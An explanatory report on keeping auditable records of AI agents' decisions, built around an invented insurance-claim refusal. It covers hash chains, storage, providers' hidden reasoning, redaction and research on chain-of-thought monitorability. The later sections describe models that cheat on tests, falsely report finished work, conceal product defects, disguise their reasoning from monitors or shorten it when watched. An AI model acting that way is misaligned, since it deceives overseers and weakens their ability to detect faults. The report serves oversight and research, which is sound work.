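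Some groups already fill the gap with their own additions. *Observability*, a proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project for networks of agents, adds an audit span to the trace when an agent lacks permission for an action. The span records the type of event and the outcome. The insurer could add a similar span for approvals. Its needs are fairly simple as long as each agent works for one department under one standing permission, but they become harder to meet once agents from several departments call each other. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns the job of keeping the records coherent to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

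### The kitchen claim as a record

A shortened record of the faulty session might look like this. The names and figures are invented, and the hashes stand for full texts stored separately.

```
Session 88417, household claims, 14 March 2026, 10:42

INSTRUCTIONS
  prompt              household-claims, version 31     hash 7c1e...
  agent program       version 4.2
  model requested     claims-model
  model that answered claims-model-2026-02-10
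  temperature         1.0, no seed

CONTEXT
  claim               washing machine leak, damage on 12 March 2026
  search results      HW-2025, valid 1 March 2025 to 28 February 2026
                      HW-2026, valid from 1 March 2026
  document opened     HW-2025                          hash a90b...

WRITTEN REASONING     (provider's summary)
  model call 1        "I need the customer's policy."
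  model call 2        "The policy excludes leaks from appliances."
  reasoning tokens    38 and 412

ACTIONS
  search_policies     customer 20716                   success, 0.3 s
  open_document       HW-2025                          success, 0.2 s
  send_letter         refusal under clause 14(c)       hash e2f4...

AUTHORITY
  acting for          household claims department
  permission          may refuse claims up to 5,000 euros alone
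  approval            none

OUTCOME
  3 June 2026         customer complains
  17 June 2026        claims handler overturns the refusal
```

A simple program could find the fault in this record without reading any reasoning. The damage occurred on 12 March, the wording the agent opened had expired on 28 February, and the agent refused the claim. The search results help locate the cause. They include both wordings, so the agent had the right one available but opened the other. If they had included only HW-2025, the investigator would look for a failed database update instead.

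The written reasoning mentions no dates, which weakly suggests that the agent never compared them. The provider's summary may have left the comparison out, or the agent may have relied on something it did not write. The reasoning would matter more in a dispute about "reasonable care", where no date settles the case and a reviewer has to judge the argument itself.

### Why a rerun cannot replace the output

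An insurer that wants to save space might store only the inputs and settings, and regenerate the reasoning on request. Some providers accept a seed, a number that fixes the random choices a model makes. But according to OpenTelemetry's description of the seed attribute, requests with the same seed are only "more likely" to return the same result.

Small differences build up because each call in a session depends on the text of the calls before it. Suppose each call had a 75% chance of repeating word for word, roughly the rate for the older OpenAI model mentioned earlier, independently of the other calls. A 40-call session would then have a 0.75⁴⁰ chance of repeating exactly, or about 1 in 100,000. Even if a rerun reaches the same decision, its reasoning is evidence about a different session, and the investigator needs to know what the agent wrote in March. By June, the provider may also have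 retired the model, and the policy search may return different documents.

The insurer therefore has to store outputs when the agent produces them. It should also check the stored text against the reported token count. If the provider reports 412 reasoning tokens and the saved text is one short sentence, that text is not all of the written reasoning.

### Detecting later changes

Once a complaint arrives, some people at the insurer may have reason to alter the record. For instance, someone might delete HW-2026 from the search results so that the agent appears to have had no choice. A hash chain makes such a change detectable.

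A hash function H turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing a single character produces a quite different string, and designers choose the function so that finding a second text with the same hash is impractical. In a chain, the hash of each entry covers the entry itself and the hash before it. If eᵢ is entry number i, then

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the search results are entry 2 of the session. Editing them changes h₂, and because each hash depends on the one before it, h₃ and every later hash change too. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds the first mismatch at entry 2.

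A person with full control of the log could edit entry 2 and recompute all the later hashes, and the new chain would be consistent. To detect this, the insurer must keep a copy of the latest hash where that person cannot reach it, for example by sending it to an outside auditor every evening. The rewritten chain will not match the hash the auditor received in March.

Nian and colleagues rank this kind of protection on a scale from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, the system only lets people add entries. At level 2, the system links entries in a hash chain, and at level 3 it also signs them digitally, so that an outsider can verify them without trusting the system. Whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false version, so the outside copy remains useful. Only two of the approaches the paper surveys offer tamper-evident or cryptographically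 protected records. In the paper's tests, checking actions before execution and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Model calls take seconds, so the added delay does not explain why so few approaches offer such records.

A hash chain protects only what the logging program wrote. If the program saved the document the agent opened but not the other search result, the chain would be valid even though the decisive fact was missing. The chain would also be valid if a tool call never reached the log. Nian and colleagues point out that their measure of coverage cannot by itself distinguish a phase that did not happen from one that happened without leaving an entry. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase, and regard the problem as open.

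An auditor can partly check whether a session record is complete by comparing it with records that other parties keep, as accountants do. The provider's bill lists calls and tokens, the policy database has its own access log, and the mailing system records how many letters it sent. If the provider charged for 41 calls and the session record contains 40, one is missing. This comparison finds omitted events much more easily than omitted details, because no outside party knows what the claims agent's search results should have looked like in the log.

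### How much there is to store

A full record seems expensive mainly because the agent program re-sends the whole context with every model call. In OpenTelemetry's worked example of a weather question, the second model call's input repeats the question and the tool request, which are already in the first call's span, and adds only the tool's answer.

Suppose one of the insurer's sessions has 40 model calls and produces 50,000 tokens of new text in all, counting instructions, documents, reasoning and tool results. (That is far longer than the kitchen claim, which had two model calls.) If the text arrives evenly, each call adds 1,250 tokens. A log that saves the full context every time then holds

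1,250 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1,250 × 820 = 1,025,000 tokens.

A token of English text takes about 4 bytes, so this comes to roughly 4 MB a session. A million sessions a month take about 4 TB. Storing each piece of text only once takes 200 KB a session (50,000 tokens × 4 bytes), or about 200 GB a month.

| | One session | One month | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full context at every call | 4 MB | 4 TB | 240 TB |
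| Each piece of text once | 200 KB | 200 GB | 12 TB |

How long the insurer must keep its logs is a legal question, and five years is only an example. The gap between the rows widens with longer sessions, because the full log grows with the square of the number of calls. A session with ten times as many calls of the same size would take up about 400 MB if the insurer logged the full context, and 2 MB if it stored each piece once.

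The usual way to store text once is to file each piece under its hash. The entry for a model call lists the hashes of the pieces that went into the context, in order. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes a similar design, in which each record consists mostly of identifiers, hashes and labels and points to the content in a separate store. With two new pieces per call and 32 bytes per hash, these lists of hashes add about 50 KB a session, or 50 GB a month. The insurer can recover some of that space because thousands of sessions share the same instructions and policy wordings, and the store needs only one copy of each.

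These lists must come from what the program actually sent. The bug in Anthropic's coding agent kept deleting old reasoning from the context, so a log built on the assumption that the program re-sent everything would have shown text the model no longer had. To guard against this, the insurer can also save a hash of the complete context as it left the program. If the pieces on the list, joined together, produce the same hash, the reconstruction is exact.

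Even 4 TB a month is manageable for a company of this size, though many monitoring products limit the size of a single attribute. Sampling, which kept the overhead of Google's tracing system low, would save little money here and could lose the one session that a customer later disputes. The more serious problem is that the store fills up with customers' personal data. If the insurer keeps the text apart from the traces, it can restrict who reads the text, and it can delete a customer's text without breaking the hash chain, which contains only hashes. After a deletion, an auditor can still confirm that nobody altered the entry, but can no longer judge whether the agent reasoned well.

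## How much of the reasoning can a customer see?

In the record of the kitchen claim, the model call that led to the refusal used 412 reasoning tokens, but the provider gave the insurer only one sentence of reasoning and kept the rest. The reasoning a customer receives depends on the provider, the model and the settings, and the terms change so often that any statement about them needs a date.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared these terms as part of a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, ranging from token counts to off-switches. One mechanism is "chain-of-thought monitorability", which Ansari uses to mean that the provider exposes the model's reasoning well enough for someone else to check that it follows a permitted pattern, detect deception, and see how the prompt led to the answer. Ansari rates it "currently deployable", the best of four ratings,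 because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each offered some form of it in their May 2026 documentation.

That rating means only that a major provider has the basic technology in production. An engineer who had not previously worked on the paper re-rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and put this one a step lower, at "near-term", which allows two to three years for further integration. The engineer found it hard to separate showing the reasoning from trusting it, and doubted that three providers' different designs counted as one mechanism. Ansari kept the higher rating, but scored the mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary and found it adequate against only two, users with low and medium resources. Auditors should prefer the engineer's rating because they have to rely on the displayed reasoning.

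### What each provider returns

According to Ansari, Anthropic returns the raw reasoning to customers who ask for it and OpenAI returns a summary. Ansari also says that Google shows the full text in its web console but sends only an encrypted signature through its API, the interface that customers' programs use. The providers' current documentation contradicts Ansari's account of Anthropic and Google.

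Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw reasoning. Ansari lists "enabled" as a display mode that returns it, but "enabled" belongs to a different setting, which turns reasoning on in some older models. The entry was probably already out of date in May, since AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) lists full reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and summaries for the Claude 4 models. Google sends summaries through its API when a program requests them. Google Cloud's *Thinking* confirms this, though it calls the text in the console "full" in one place and "summarized" in another. Ansari acknowledges that the check of the providers' documents was a keyword search, not a line-by-line reading.

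| Route | Readable reasoning | Encrypted reasoning | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, GPT-5.5 | Summary on request | On request | 4 June 2026 |
| Anthropic API, models up to Claude Fable 5.2 | Summary, hidden by default on newer models | Yes | 25 November 2026 |
| Google Gemini API | Summary on request | Yes | 6 September 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Summary on request, shown by default in the console | Yes | 26 August 2026 |
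| Claude 4 models on AWS Bedrock | Summary | Yes | January 2026 |
| gpt-oss on the deployer's own computers | All of it | Not needed | Undated |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also report the number of reasoning tokens, so their designs now look similar, each with a summary, an encrypted block and a token count. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* covers GPT-5.5. Newer models probably work the same way, because Vercel, which offers many companies' models through one interface, describes the same summary option next to an example with GPT-6 Astra.

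The encrypted block lets the model resume its earlier reasoning. When an agent calls a tool, the deployer's program sends the block back with the tool's result, and the provider decrypts it for the model. The insurer may therefore hold a complete copy of the reasoning behind the kitchen claim that it cannot read.

Buying the same model from a cloud company doesn't seem to let a customer see more of the reasoning. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same encrypted field for Claude that Anthropic's own customers receive. A special contract might give more access. Anthropic's *使用擴展思考進行構建*, an older guide in Chinese, told customers with a rare need for the full reasoning of Claude 4 models to contact the sales team. The insurer should ask about this before it signs.

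A deployer that downloads and runs an open-weight model can see all of its written reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host this model to return the raw reasoning unless the caller excludes it, and adds that OpenAI's own hosted models will not offer this "for the time being". The guide also tells developers to drop old reasoning from the context once the model has given its final answer, so the insurer's logging program has to save the text before then. Self-hosting also gives access to the model's internal activations, but the insurer has to run the hardware and may have to accept a weaker model.

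### Summaries that stop arriving

Even a deployer who is content with summaries may stop receiving them after changing models. Claude Opus 4.6 returns summaries by default, but Claude Opus 5.5 returns an empty field unless the deployer requests the text. An insurer that moved its agents from the older model to the newer one without changing this setting would still pay for the reasoning but log blank entries. Its letters would go out as usual, perhaps slightly faster because the answer would no longer wait for the summary to stream.

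Developers have reported sudden gaps too. JD42's post on OpenAI's forum, *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*, describes one kind of summary coming back empty. In *Missing Gemini thought summaries*, a developer reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview stopped returning summaries for requests that had returned them before, while the streaming version of the same call still worked. Each is a single report and could have a mundane cause. But *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese edition of Google's guide, tells developers that their code must always handle an empty or missing summary.

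Checking the stored text against the token count will reveal such gaps, and an alert can tell an engineer when they become frequent.

Some recent Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls for the person watching the agent. When the deployer requests summaries, these updates arrive in the same form as summarized reasoning. A reviewer who reads "Checked the policy, now writing the letter" in the log can't tell from the format whether it is a summary of the agent's reasoning or a progress update.

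### Why providers withhold the rest

The providers explain only briefly why they show users summaries of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says users see only summaries "for safety", and Anthropic says summaries prevent misuse. There are at least three more specific reasons.

One reason developers hide a model's reasoning is to make the model harder to imitate. A competitor can train its own model on the reasoning of a better one, and a model learns more from worked steps than from answers alone. When OpenAI launched o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding the reasoning. Anthropic also tries to stop users from getting around the summary, and several of its newer models may refuse requests to reveal their internal reasoning in the reply. These refusals carry the label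 "reasoning_extraction".

Raw reasoning can also contain material that the provider would not allow in an answer. A model deciding whether to refuse a dangerous question may first write down part of the answer. Anthropic sometimes withholds such passages even from the summary and returns an encrypted block instead.

The third reason is that customers who read the raw reasoning will complain when it is rude, confused or embarrassing, and the provider will be tempted to train the model to reason more presentably. The model might then learn to write reasoning that looks good while its decisions stay the same. OpenAI argued in 2024 that it could usefully monitor a model's reasoning only if it had not trained the model to make that reasoning please users, and said it did not want to show customers reasoning from a model without that training.

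These are reasonable grounds for not sending raw reasoning to every customer, but weak ones for keeping it from an auditor. An auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement and read a few hundred sessions in a controlled setting, without taking away anything that could be used to train a rival model. The argument about training even depends on somebody reading the raw text, since keeping it honest would otherwise be pointless.

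### The sentence an auditor needs

At about three-quarters of a word per token, 412 tokens is roughly 300 words. The summary in the kitchen claim is six words long: "The policy excludes leaks from appliances." It summarizes the conclusion fairly, but the investigator needs to know why the agent opened the old wording. The original reasoning might have included any of several explanations, all invented for this example.

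| What the agent might have written | What the insurer should do |
|---|---|
| "Two wordings came up. I'll open the first." | Change the search so that it returns only the wording in force |
| "She joined in 2025, so the 2025 wording applies." | State in the instructions that the date of the damage decides |
| "The 2026 wording may cover this, but a refusal closes the claim sooner." | Stop the agent from refusing claims until someone understands the cause |

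After any of these sentences, the agent could find the exclusion and refuse the claim, and the summary could be the same six words. Changing the search would not correct an agent that tends to refuse claims because refusing is quick.

Anthropic uses a different model to write the summaries and says that they preserve the key ideas. But the summarizing model has no information about what this insurer considers important. If 300 words of reasoning about an exclusion clause include a remark about which document to open, the summary will likely leave out that remark as an aside.

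The insurer could use an open-weight model to estimate how much harder it is to audit from summaries than from full reasoning. It would run the model on, say, 200 old claims whose faults it already knows, save the full reasoning, and have a second model summarize it. One group of claims handlers would look for the cause of each fault in the full reasoning, and another group would look in the summaries. The difference between their success rates would be only a rough estimate, since the provider's models and its summarizer may behave differently.

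A simpler remedy is to have the agent state its grounds in the output the insurer receives. Before sending a refusal, the agent could fill in a form with the date of the damage, the wording it applied, the dates when that wording was valid, and the clause. In the kitchen claim, the form would either show the mismatch or contain a wrong date that a program could detect. The insurer should ask for the grounds of the decision rather than a transcript of the agent's thinking, which Anthropic's models may refuse to give. The form is still written for a reader, though, and the agent may have decided on other grounds.

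### Agents inside other companies' software

The insurer may also buy some agents rather than build them, for example a claims package from a software company that calls a provider's model. The software company is then the provider's customer, so it receives the encrypted block, the token count and, if it asked for one, the summary. The insurer receives whatever the package passes on, which may be only the letter.

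Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves session logs on the user's computer. McCanna opened these logs and found a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. McCanna warns readers to learn this "before you promise anyone an audit trail".

The insurer can't fill the gap afterwards, because the package may never have requested summaries, and blocks from several of Anthropic's newest models work only in the account that produced them or in a linked one. The purchase contract should therefore require the seller to turn summaries on, name the model and version behind each decision, and hand over session records along with the documents the agent opened. Those records would be enough to settle the kitchen claim, but not a dispute over "reasonable care".

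### Personal data and zero retention

A reasoning log repeats the personal details in a claim and may add the agent's own guesses, such as a suspicion of fraud or of a drinking problem. European data protection law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. Keeping full logs of a million sessions a month is hard to justify under that law unless the insurer can say what each part is for.

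Many companies reduce the risk by limiting what the provider keeps. Ansari found in May 2026 that OpenAI by default keeps logs of prompts and responses for 30 days to investigate abuse. Customers that OpenAI approves for zero data retention can avoid this storage. Under its standard terms, Google's cloud service keeps prompts for 90 days if an automated classifier flags suspicious activity.

None of these periods would have helped with the kitchen claim. The agent refused it on 14 March and the customer complained on 3 June, but a 30-day log would have expired on 13 April. Ninety days would have been long enough, but a routine letter about washing machines would not have triggered an abuse classifier. Providers keep these logs to protect themselves from misuse, so a deployer that needs evidence has to keep its own.

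Under zero retention, OpenAI's customers have to request the encrypted reasoning in each call, or no usable copy survives on either side. Customers who request it hold the only copy but can't read it. They also can't remove the name of one of their own customers from it, so they have to delete the whole block if asked to erase that person's data.

### What redaction removes

Redaction is a possible compromise, since a program can remove names, addresses and account numbers before anyone stores the text, but it can also remove details needed to find a fault. Names hardly matter in the kitchen claim, but dates do, and many redaction schemes remove dates because they help to identify people. One standard in American health privacy law, for example, keeps only the year. Under that standard, the record would show that the damage happened in 2026, the old wording was valid from 2025 to 2026, and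 the new wording was valid from 2026. Either wording could then apply to the damage, so the record would no longer show the fault.

Medical researchers sometimes shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which keeps them in order. This gives little protection in an insurer's log, because thousands of customers have the same policy wording and anyone who knows it took effect on 1 March can work out the shift. A safer method is to compute the relevant fact before redacting and store the result, in this case that the wording had expired 12 days before the damage.

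That works for rules the insurer has thought of in advance, but not for the stolen bicycle, where a decision about "reasonable care" may depend on the customer having left it unlocked because she felt faint. If a redaction program removes the medical detail, a reviewer will think the customer was simply careless and the refusal was sound, so someone has to be able to see the unredacted original.

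### Compromises that could work

The insurer can keep the full text for a limited time, based on how long its own complaints take to arrive and resolve. The customer with the flooded kitchen took 81 days to complain and a handler needed 14 more to overturn the refusal, so a 90-day limit would have deleted the record during the investigation. A complaint should therefore suspend deletion. Refusals also need a longer limit than payments, because a customer who was wrongly paid will not complain. The insurer has to check payments early, while the text still exists, and can then keep only the verdict.

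Within that period, most reviewers can work from a redacted copy. A few named people can open the original after recording a reason, and the system should log each time they do. This costs little and addresses much of the worry about staff browsing through records of customers' illnesses, though it doesn't protect against theft of the whole data store.

The insurer could also store the encrypted blocks unread, under an agreement that the provider will open specified blocks when a claim goes to court or an auditor draws them in a sample. Until then, the provider's trade secrets and the customers' data would stay protected. Ansari notes that Anthropic has not published how it replaces its keys, so the contract would also need to ensure that a block stored in March can still be decrypted in June.

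Finally, the provider could read the reasoning itself. OpenAI already does some of this. Its *Using GPT-6* states that the company's systems monitor GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer and users intended, and raise alerts when necessary. That monitoring won't detect an expired policy wording, because OpenAI doesn't know which wording applies to which customer. The insurer would have to supply the session record and its own question, such as "Did the agent compare the date of the damage with the dates of the wording?" The provider's monitor would apply the question to the raw reasoning and return only a label and perhaps a short quotation. Under zero retention, it would have to do this during the session, because the text isn't kept afterwards. The insurer would also be trusting the provider to report faults in its own model, so it might want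 an outside assessor with access to the raw reasoning to check a sample of the labels.

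## Does written reasoning reveal why a model acted as it did?

Suppose the provider reads the 412 tokens of reasoning behind the kitchen claim and finds the sentence "Two wordings came up. I'll open the first." That sentence may describe the agent's action correctly but give the wrong reason for it. The investigator would naturally conclude that the order of the search results caused the refusal, but the agent might have opened the old wording whatever the order, for instance because the customer joined in 2025.

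### Faithfulness and monitorability

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer, and monitorable if a given monitor can use it to predict the behaviour it is meant to detect. Reasoning can have either quality without the other. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, December 2025) points out that faithful reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the reverse example of a model that uses the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication without writing it down. The text is not fully faithful because it leaves out part of the computation, but a monitor that can work out 2 × 2 can still follow every line.

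OpenAI concentrates on monitorability because a monitor doesn't need full faithfulness, and because nobody understands the model's internal computation well enough to measure faithfulness directly.

The insurer's operations team needs only monitorability, because it wants to know whether an agent applied an expired policy wording, and a monitor can check that from the document's name and two dates. An investigator who asks why the agent opened that document needs something much closer to faithfulness. Most of the encouraging research is about questions like the operations team's.

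### Hints that models don't mention

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning faithfully reports what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to one answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in about 39%.

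Both models date from early 2025, and a model can easily use a hint of this kind without writing anything. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued later that year that it is much harder for models to leave out reasoning that the task requires. Dhoot repeated their experiment on 11 models from 6 families. The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them, but when using the hint required a calculation, unmentioned use stayed close to the baseline.

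Most hints in an insurance file are simple. If a claims handler has left a note reading "looks like an exclusion case", an agent can follow it without any calculation, and may discuss only the policy in its written reasoning, not the note.

### Three kinds of test

To score a monitor's judgment of what influenced a model, researchers need to know the right answer, which is hard to determine. Guan and colleagues built 13 evaluations around three ways of determining it.

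| Kind of test | What the researchers do | How they know the truth | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change one thing in the input | Behaviour differs between runs with and without the change | Add the patient's own diagnosis to a medical case |
| Process | Choose problems with only a few known solutions | A correct answer almost certainly came from one of them | A physics problem for which experts listed three routes |
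| Outcome-property | Choose tasks whose output reveals what the model did | They inspect the output | An impossible coding task whose tests pass anyway, so the model must have cheated |

Process tests can measure only how often a monitor recognises a solution the model used. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used none of the possible solutions, since it may have chosen the right theorem and then made a multiplication error.

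In intervention tests, nobody can tell which individual runs the intervention affected. Suppose a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or 71% of the times the model picks that answer with the hint. Guan and colleagues give a monitor a full score for sensitivity if it attributes at least that share to the hint. They also tell the monitor in every run that the hint was present, even when it wasn't, so that it has to look for signs of influence in what the model wrote.

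The basic score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate, which is the share of sound sessions that the monitor leaves alone:

score = TPR × TNR, where TNR = 1 − false positive rate.

A monitor that flags sessions by tossing a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. (For intervention tests, the team combines the true negative rates from the runs with and without the change.)

Many researchers would use F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate (TPR), instead of TPR × TNR. But F1 depends on how common faulty sessions are. If 90% of the test sessions are faulty, a worthless monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.95 and a TPR × TNR of 0. A good monitor, with TPR and TNR both at 0.99, has an F1 of 0.99 when half the sessions are faulty but about 0.17 at the insurer's rate of 1 in 1,000. Its TPR × TNR is 0.98 in both cases. Because models misbehave at different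 rates, a ranking by F1 would partly reflect how often each one misbehaves. The claims handler with a queue of flags still needs to know the precision, which TPR × TNR leaves out.

### What the monitor gets to read

Guan and colleagues showed monitors either only the actions in each session (the tool calls, their results and the final answer), only the written reasoning, or everything. Monitors that saw only the actions did rather poorly. Those that saw only the reasoning did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best.

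OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that most of the leading models of late 2025 were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors did very badly at detecting when a model had sided with the user in judging someone's conduct. They also missed cases in which a model's tools had failed and it falsely reported that it had done the job. A model can tell such a lie without working anything out first, so it has no need to mention the lie in its written reasoning.

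All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at reading other OpenAI models' reasoning. The team didn't calibrate the monitors on ordinary traffic, so the scores don't predict how many problem-free claims sessions the monitors would flag.

The weak results for actions matter more in a dispute over "reasonable care" than in the kitchen claim, where a program can catch the expired wording.

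Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models whose training compute varied by up to about a hundredfold, and compared them at equal ability. A deployer could often replace a larger model that reasoned briefly with a smaller one that reasoned for longer and was easier to monitor. The replacement would be slightly less capable and need more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them was well off the trend.

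Follow-up questions also improved monitoring. After a model answered, the researchers asked it a question such as "Did you use the hint in a meaningful way to choose your answer?" and gave the new reasoning to the monitor. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. Giving the monitor only the model's reply helped less, because the models' reasoning contained more information than their replies.

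This is a problem for the insurer, which receives the reply and at most a summary of the reasoning. Asking the agent to reason in its visible output doesn't fully solve it. *The Monitorability Gap Between Reasoning in Thinking and Reasoning in the Output* compared six models' thinking with the reasoning in their output and found systematic differences in features such as self-talk, checking and backtracking. For some of the models, one or two such features were enough to tell the texts apart more than 90% of the time.

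In April 2026, OpenAI released the code for the score and most of the test datasets, except some tests that rely on private or restricted data. It also added results to the published safety reports for four of its existing models and promised to include them for future reasoning models as long as it relies on this kind of monitoring. Other researchers have already used the score to follow two models through training (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026) and run six of the evaluations on 12 models (*The First Few Tokens Matter*, 2026). None of the tests involves insurance claims, but the insurer could copy the intervention design using its own policies and old sessions.

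### Readable reasoning

Another approach, which takes less work, is to have a model rate the text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two ratings from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether the user could follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains every step the user would need to reach the same answer. The team checked the automated rater by deliberately damaging good reasoning. Encoding the text lowered its legibility rating, and deleting paragraphs lowered its coverage rating.

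Emmons and colleagues then rated five models on difficult questions in science, mathematics and abstract puzzles. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% to 99.9% of the maximum score, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. These scores are high, but they cover only correct answers to hard questions, where the model presumably needed its reasoning. Auditors are mostly interested in wrong decisions, many of them on easy questions. Emmons and colleagues also say that the ratings do not measure faithfulness and cannot replace tests against a model that is trying to evade its monitor.

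Even complete and readable text may not show which step mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model working on a geometry problem. The model writes that it may have made an error in the setup and should check again, and later that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally useful, but the earlier one doesn't change the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer, while the later one raises it from about 52% to 94% because it uncovers a wrong sign.

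They measured this by stopping the model before and after each step and letting it finish 50 times from each point. The importance of a step is

A = Q − V,

where V is the chance of reaching the original answer before the step and Q is the chance after it. A step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one small model's answers, only 1.8% of steps did.

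Du and colleagues then asked other models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The best model scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. For judges trained on the task, more than half of their most confident picks were correct when the answer was wrong, compared with 8% to 16% when the answer was right and the problem was like those in training. The higher figure may overstate how well these judges would help an auditor find faults, because wrong answers often went wrong at the final line, which is easy to guess.

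The same team also showed a small model anecdotes in which most readers had blamed the author, and in some runs added a hint that the author was not to blame. Without the hint, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, but only 15% did with it, because the model's answer was then usually settled before it began to reason. When the answer is already settled, even an honest mention of the hint in the reasoning does not affect it.

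The models that wrote the reasoning had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than those an insurer would buy, and most of the problems were mathematical. The measure can also mislead, because a strong model may recover from any interruption, so a logically necessary step gets an importance of zero. Still, the study gives a good reason not to let a reviewer, human or automated, point to a sentence as the cause.

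### What could make models harder to monitor

Researchers from several companies and universities warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile. There is now evidence on three ways of losing that ability: training that rewards reasoning for looking acceptable, shorter reasoning, and models that do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

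Guan and colleagues at OpenAI deliberately put training pressure on models' written reasoning. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability fell sharply, at first because the model wrote less. Later the length levelled off but monitorability kept falling, and some of the reasoning consisted of filler words such as "Weasel". They penalised another model only for mentioning three topics, including cheating on its tests. This slightly reduced monitorability in one of the 13 evaluations, possibly because those topics seldom came up in training. These were single runs, so they show that the evaluations can detect such damage but not how much pressure is safe.

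A model can also learn to disguise its reasoning without any direct penalty. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reproduced an experiment in which researchers trained gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, on invented documents. The documents taught the model to conceal product defects from customers, then described a monitor that would shut it down if its reasoning revealed this. Although the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, the model kept denying defects and became less open about this in its reasoning. A monitor caught only 39.5% of its deceptive replies.

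Shortening the reasoning does less damage. Providers have a reason to shorten it because reasoning tokens cost money and take time. Anwar and colleagues trained the same open model to give correct answers with less reasoning. After 200 training steps, its average combined rating for legibility and coverage on hard science questions had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4.

They then tried to repair these models. For each prompt x, the model writes several pieces of reasoning z, each followed by an output o. Its reward for attempt i is

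rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

The reward is high when a model's reasoning makes the output that follows it much more likely than the average reasoning for that prompt would. Vague reasoning that would fit any output gets no reward. A separate limit on how much the link between reasoning and output can change discourages the model from developing a private code. The training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool a particular one.

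| What had damaged the reasoning | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a monitor (a small coding model) | Share of cheating solutions caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents about a monitor (gpt-oss-120b) | Share of deceptive replies caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |
| Reward for brevity (gpt-oss-120b) | Average rating out of 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |

The repaired models also cheated and deceived less often. But the monitor still missed almost two-thirds of the coding model's remaining cheats, and Anwar and colleagues don't know whether the gains would persist under further training or deliberate evasion. A deployer also can't apply the repair to a provider's closed model.

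Losing written reasoning altogether is harder to repair. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can work out more before writing anything. Developers can add to this computation with recurrent depth, a design in which the model passes its internal state through some of its layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The company calls both measures imperfect proxies, but concludes that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

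GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, already fits that forecast. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Monitors that see the whole session also score significantly lower "across most output token lengths", according to the OpenAI finding quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In one test, telling Astra about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to the passage quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

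Astra's control over its reasoning has also grown quickly. Researchers measure this by instructing a model to write its reasoning in a certain way or to keep something out of it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a commentary on the model's safety report, quotes a success rate of 60.9% for reasoning of around 1,000 tokens. The rate was 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model with more control over its reasoning does not necessarily evade monitoring better. Across 12 models, *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on what the researchers asked the model to control and which evaluation they used.

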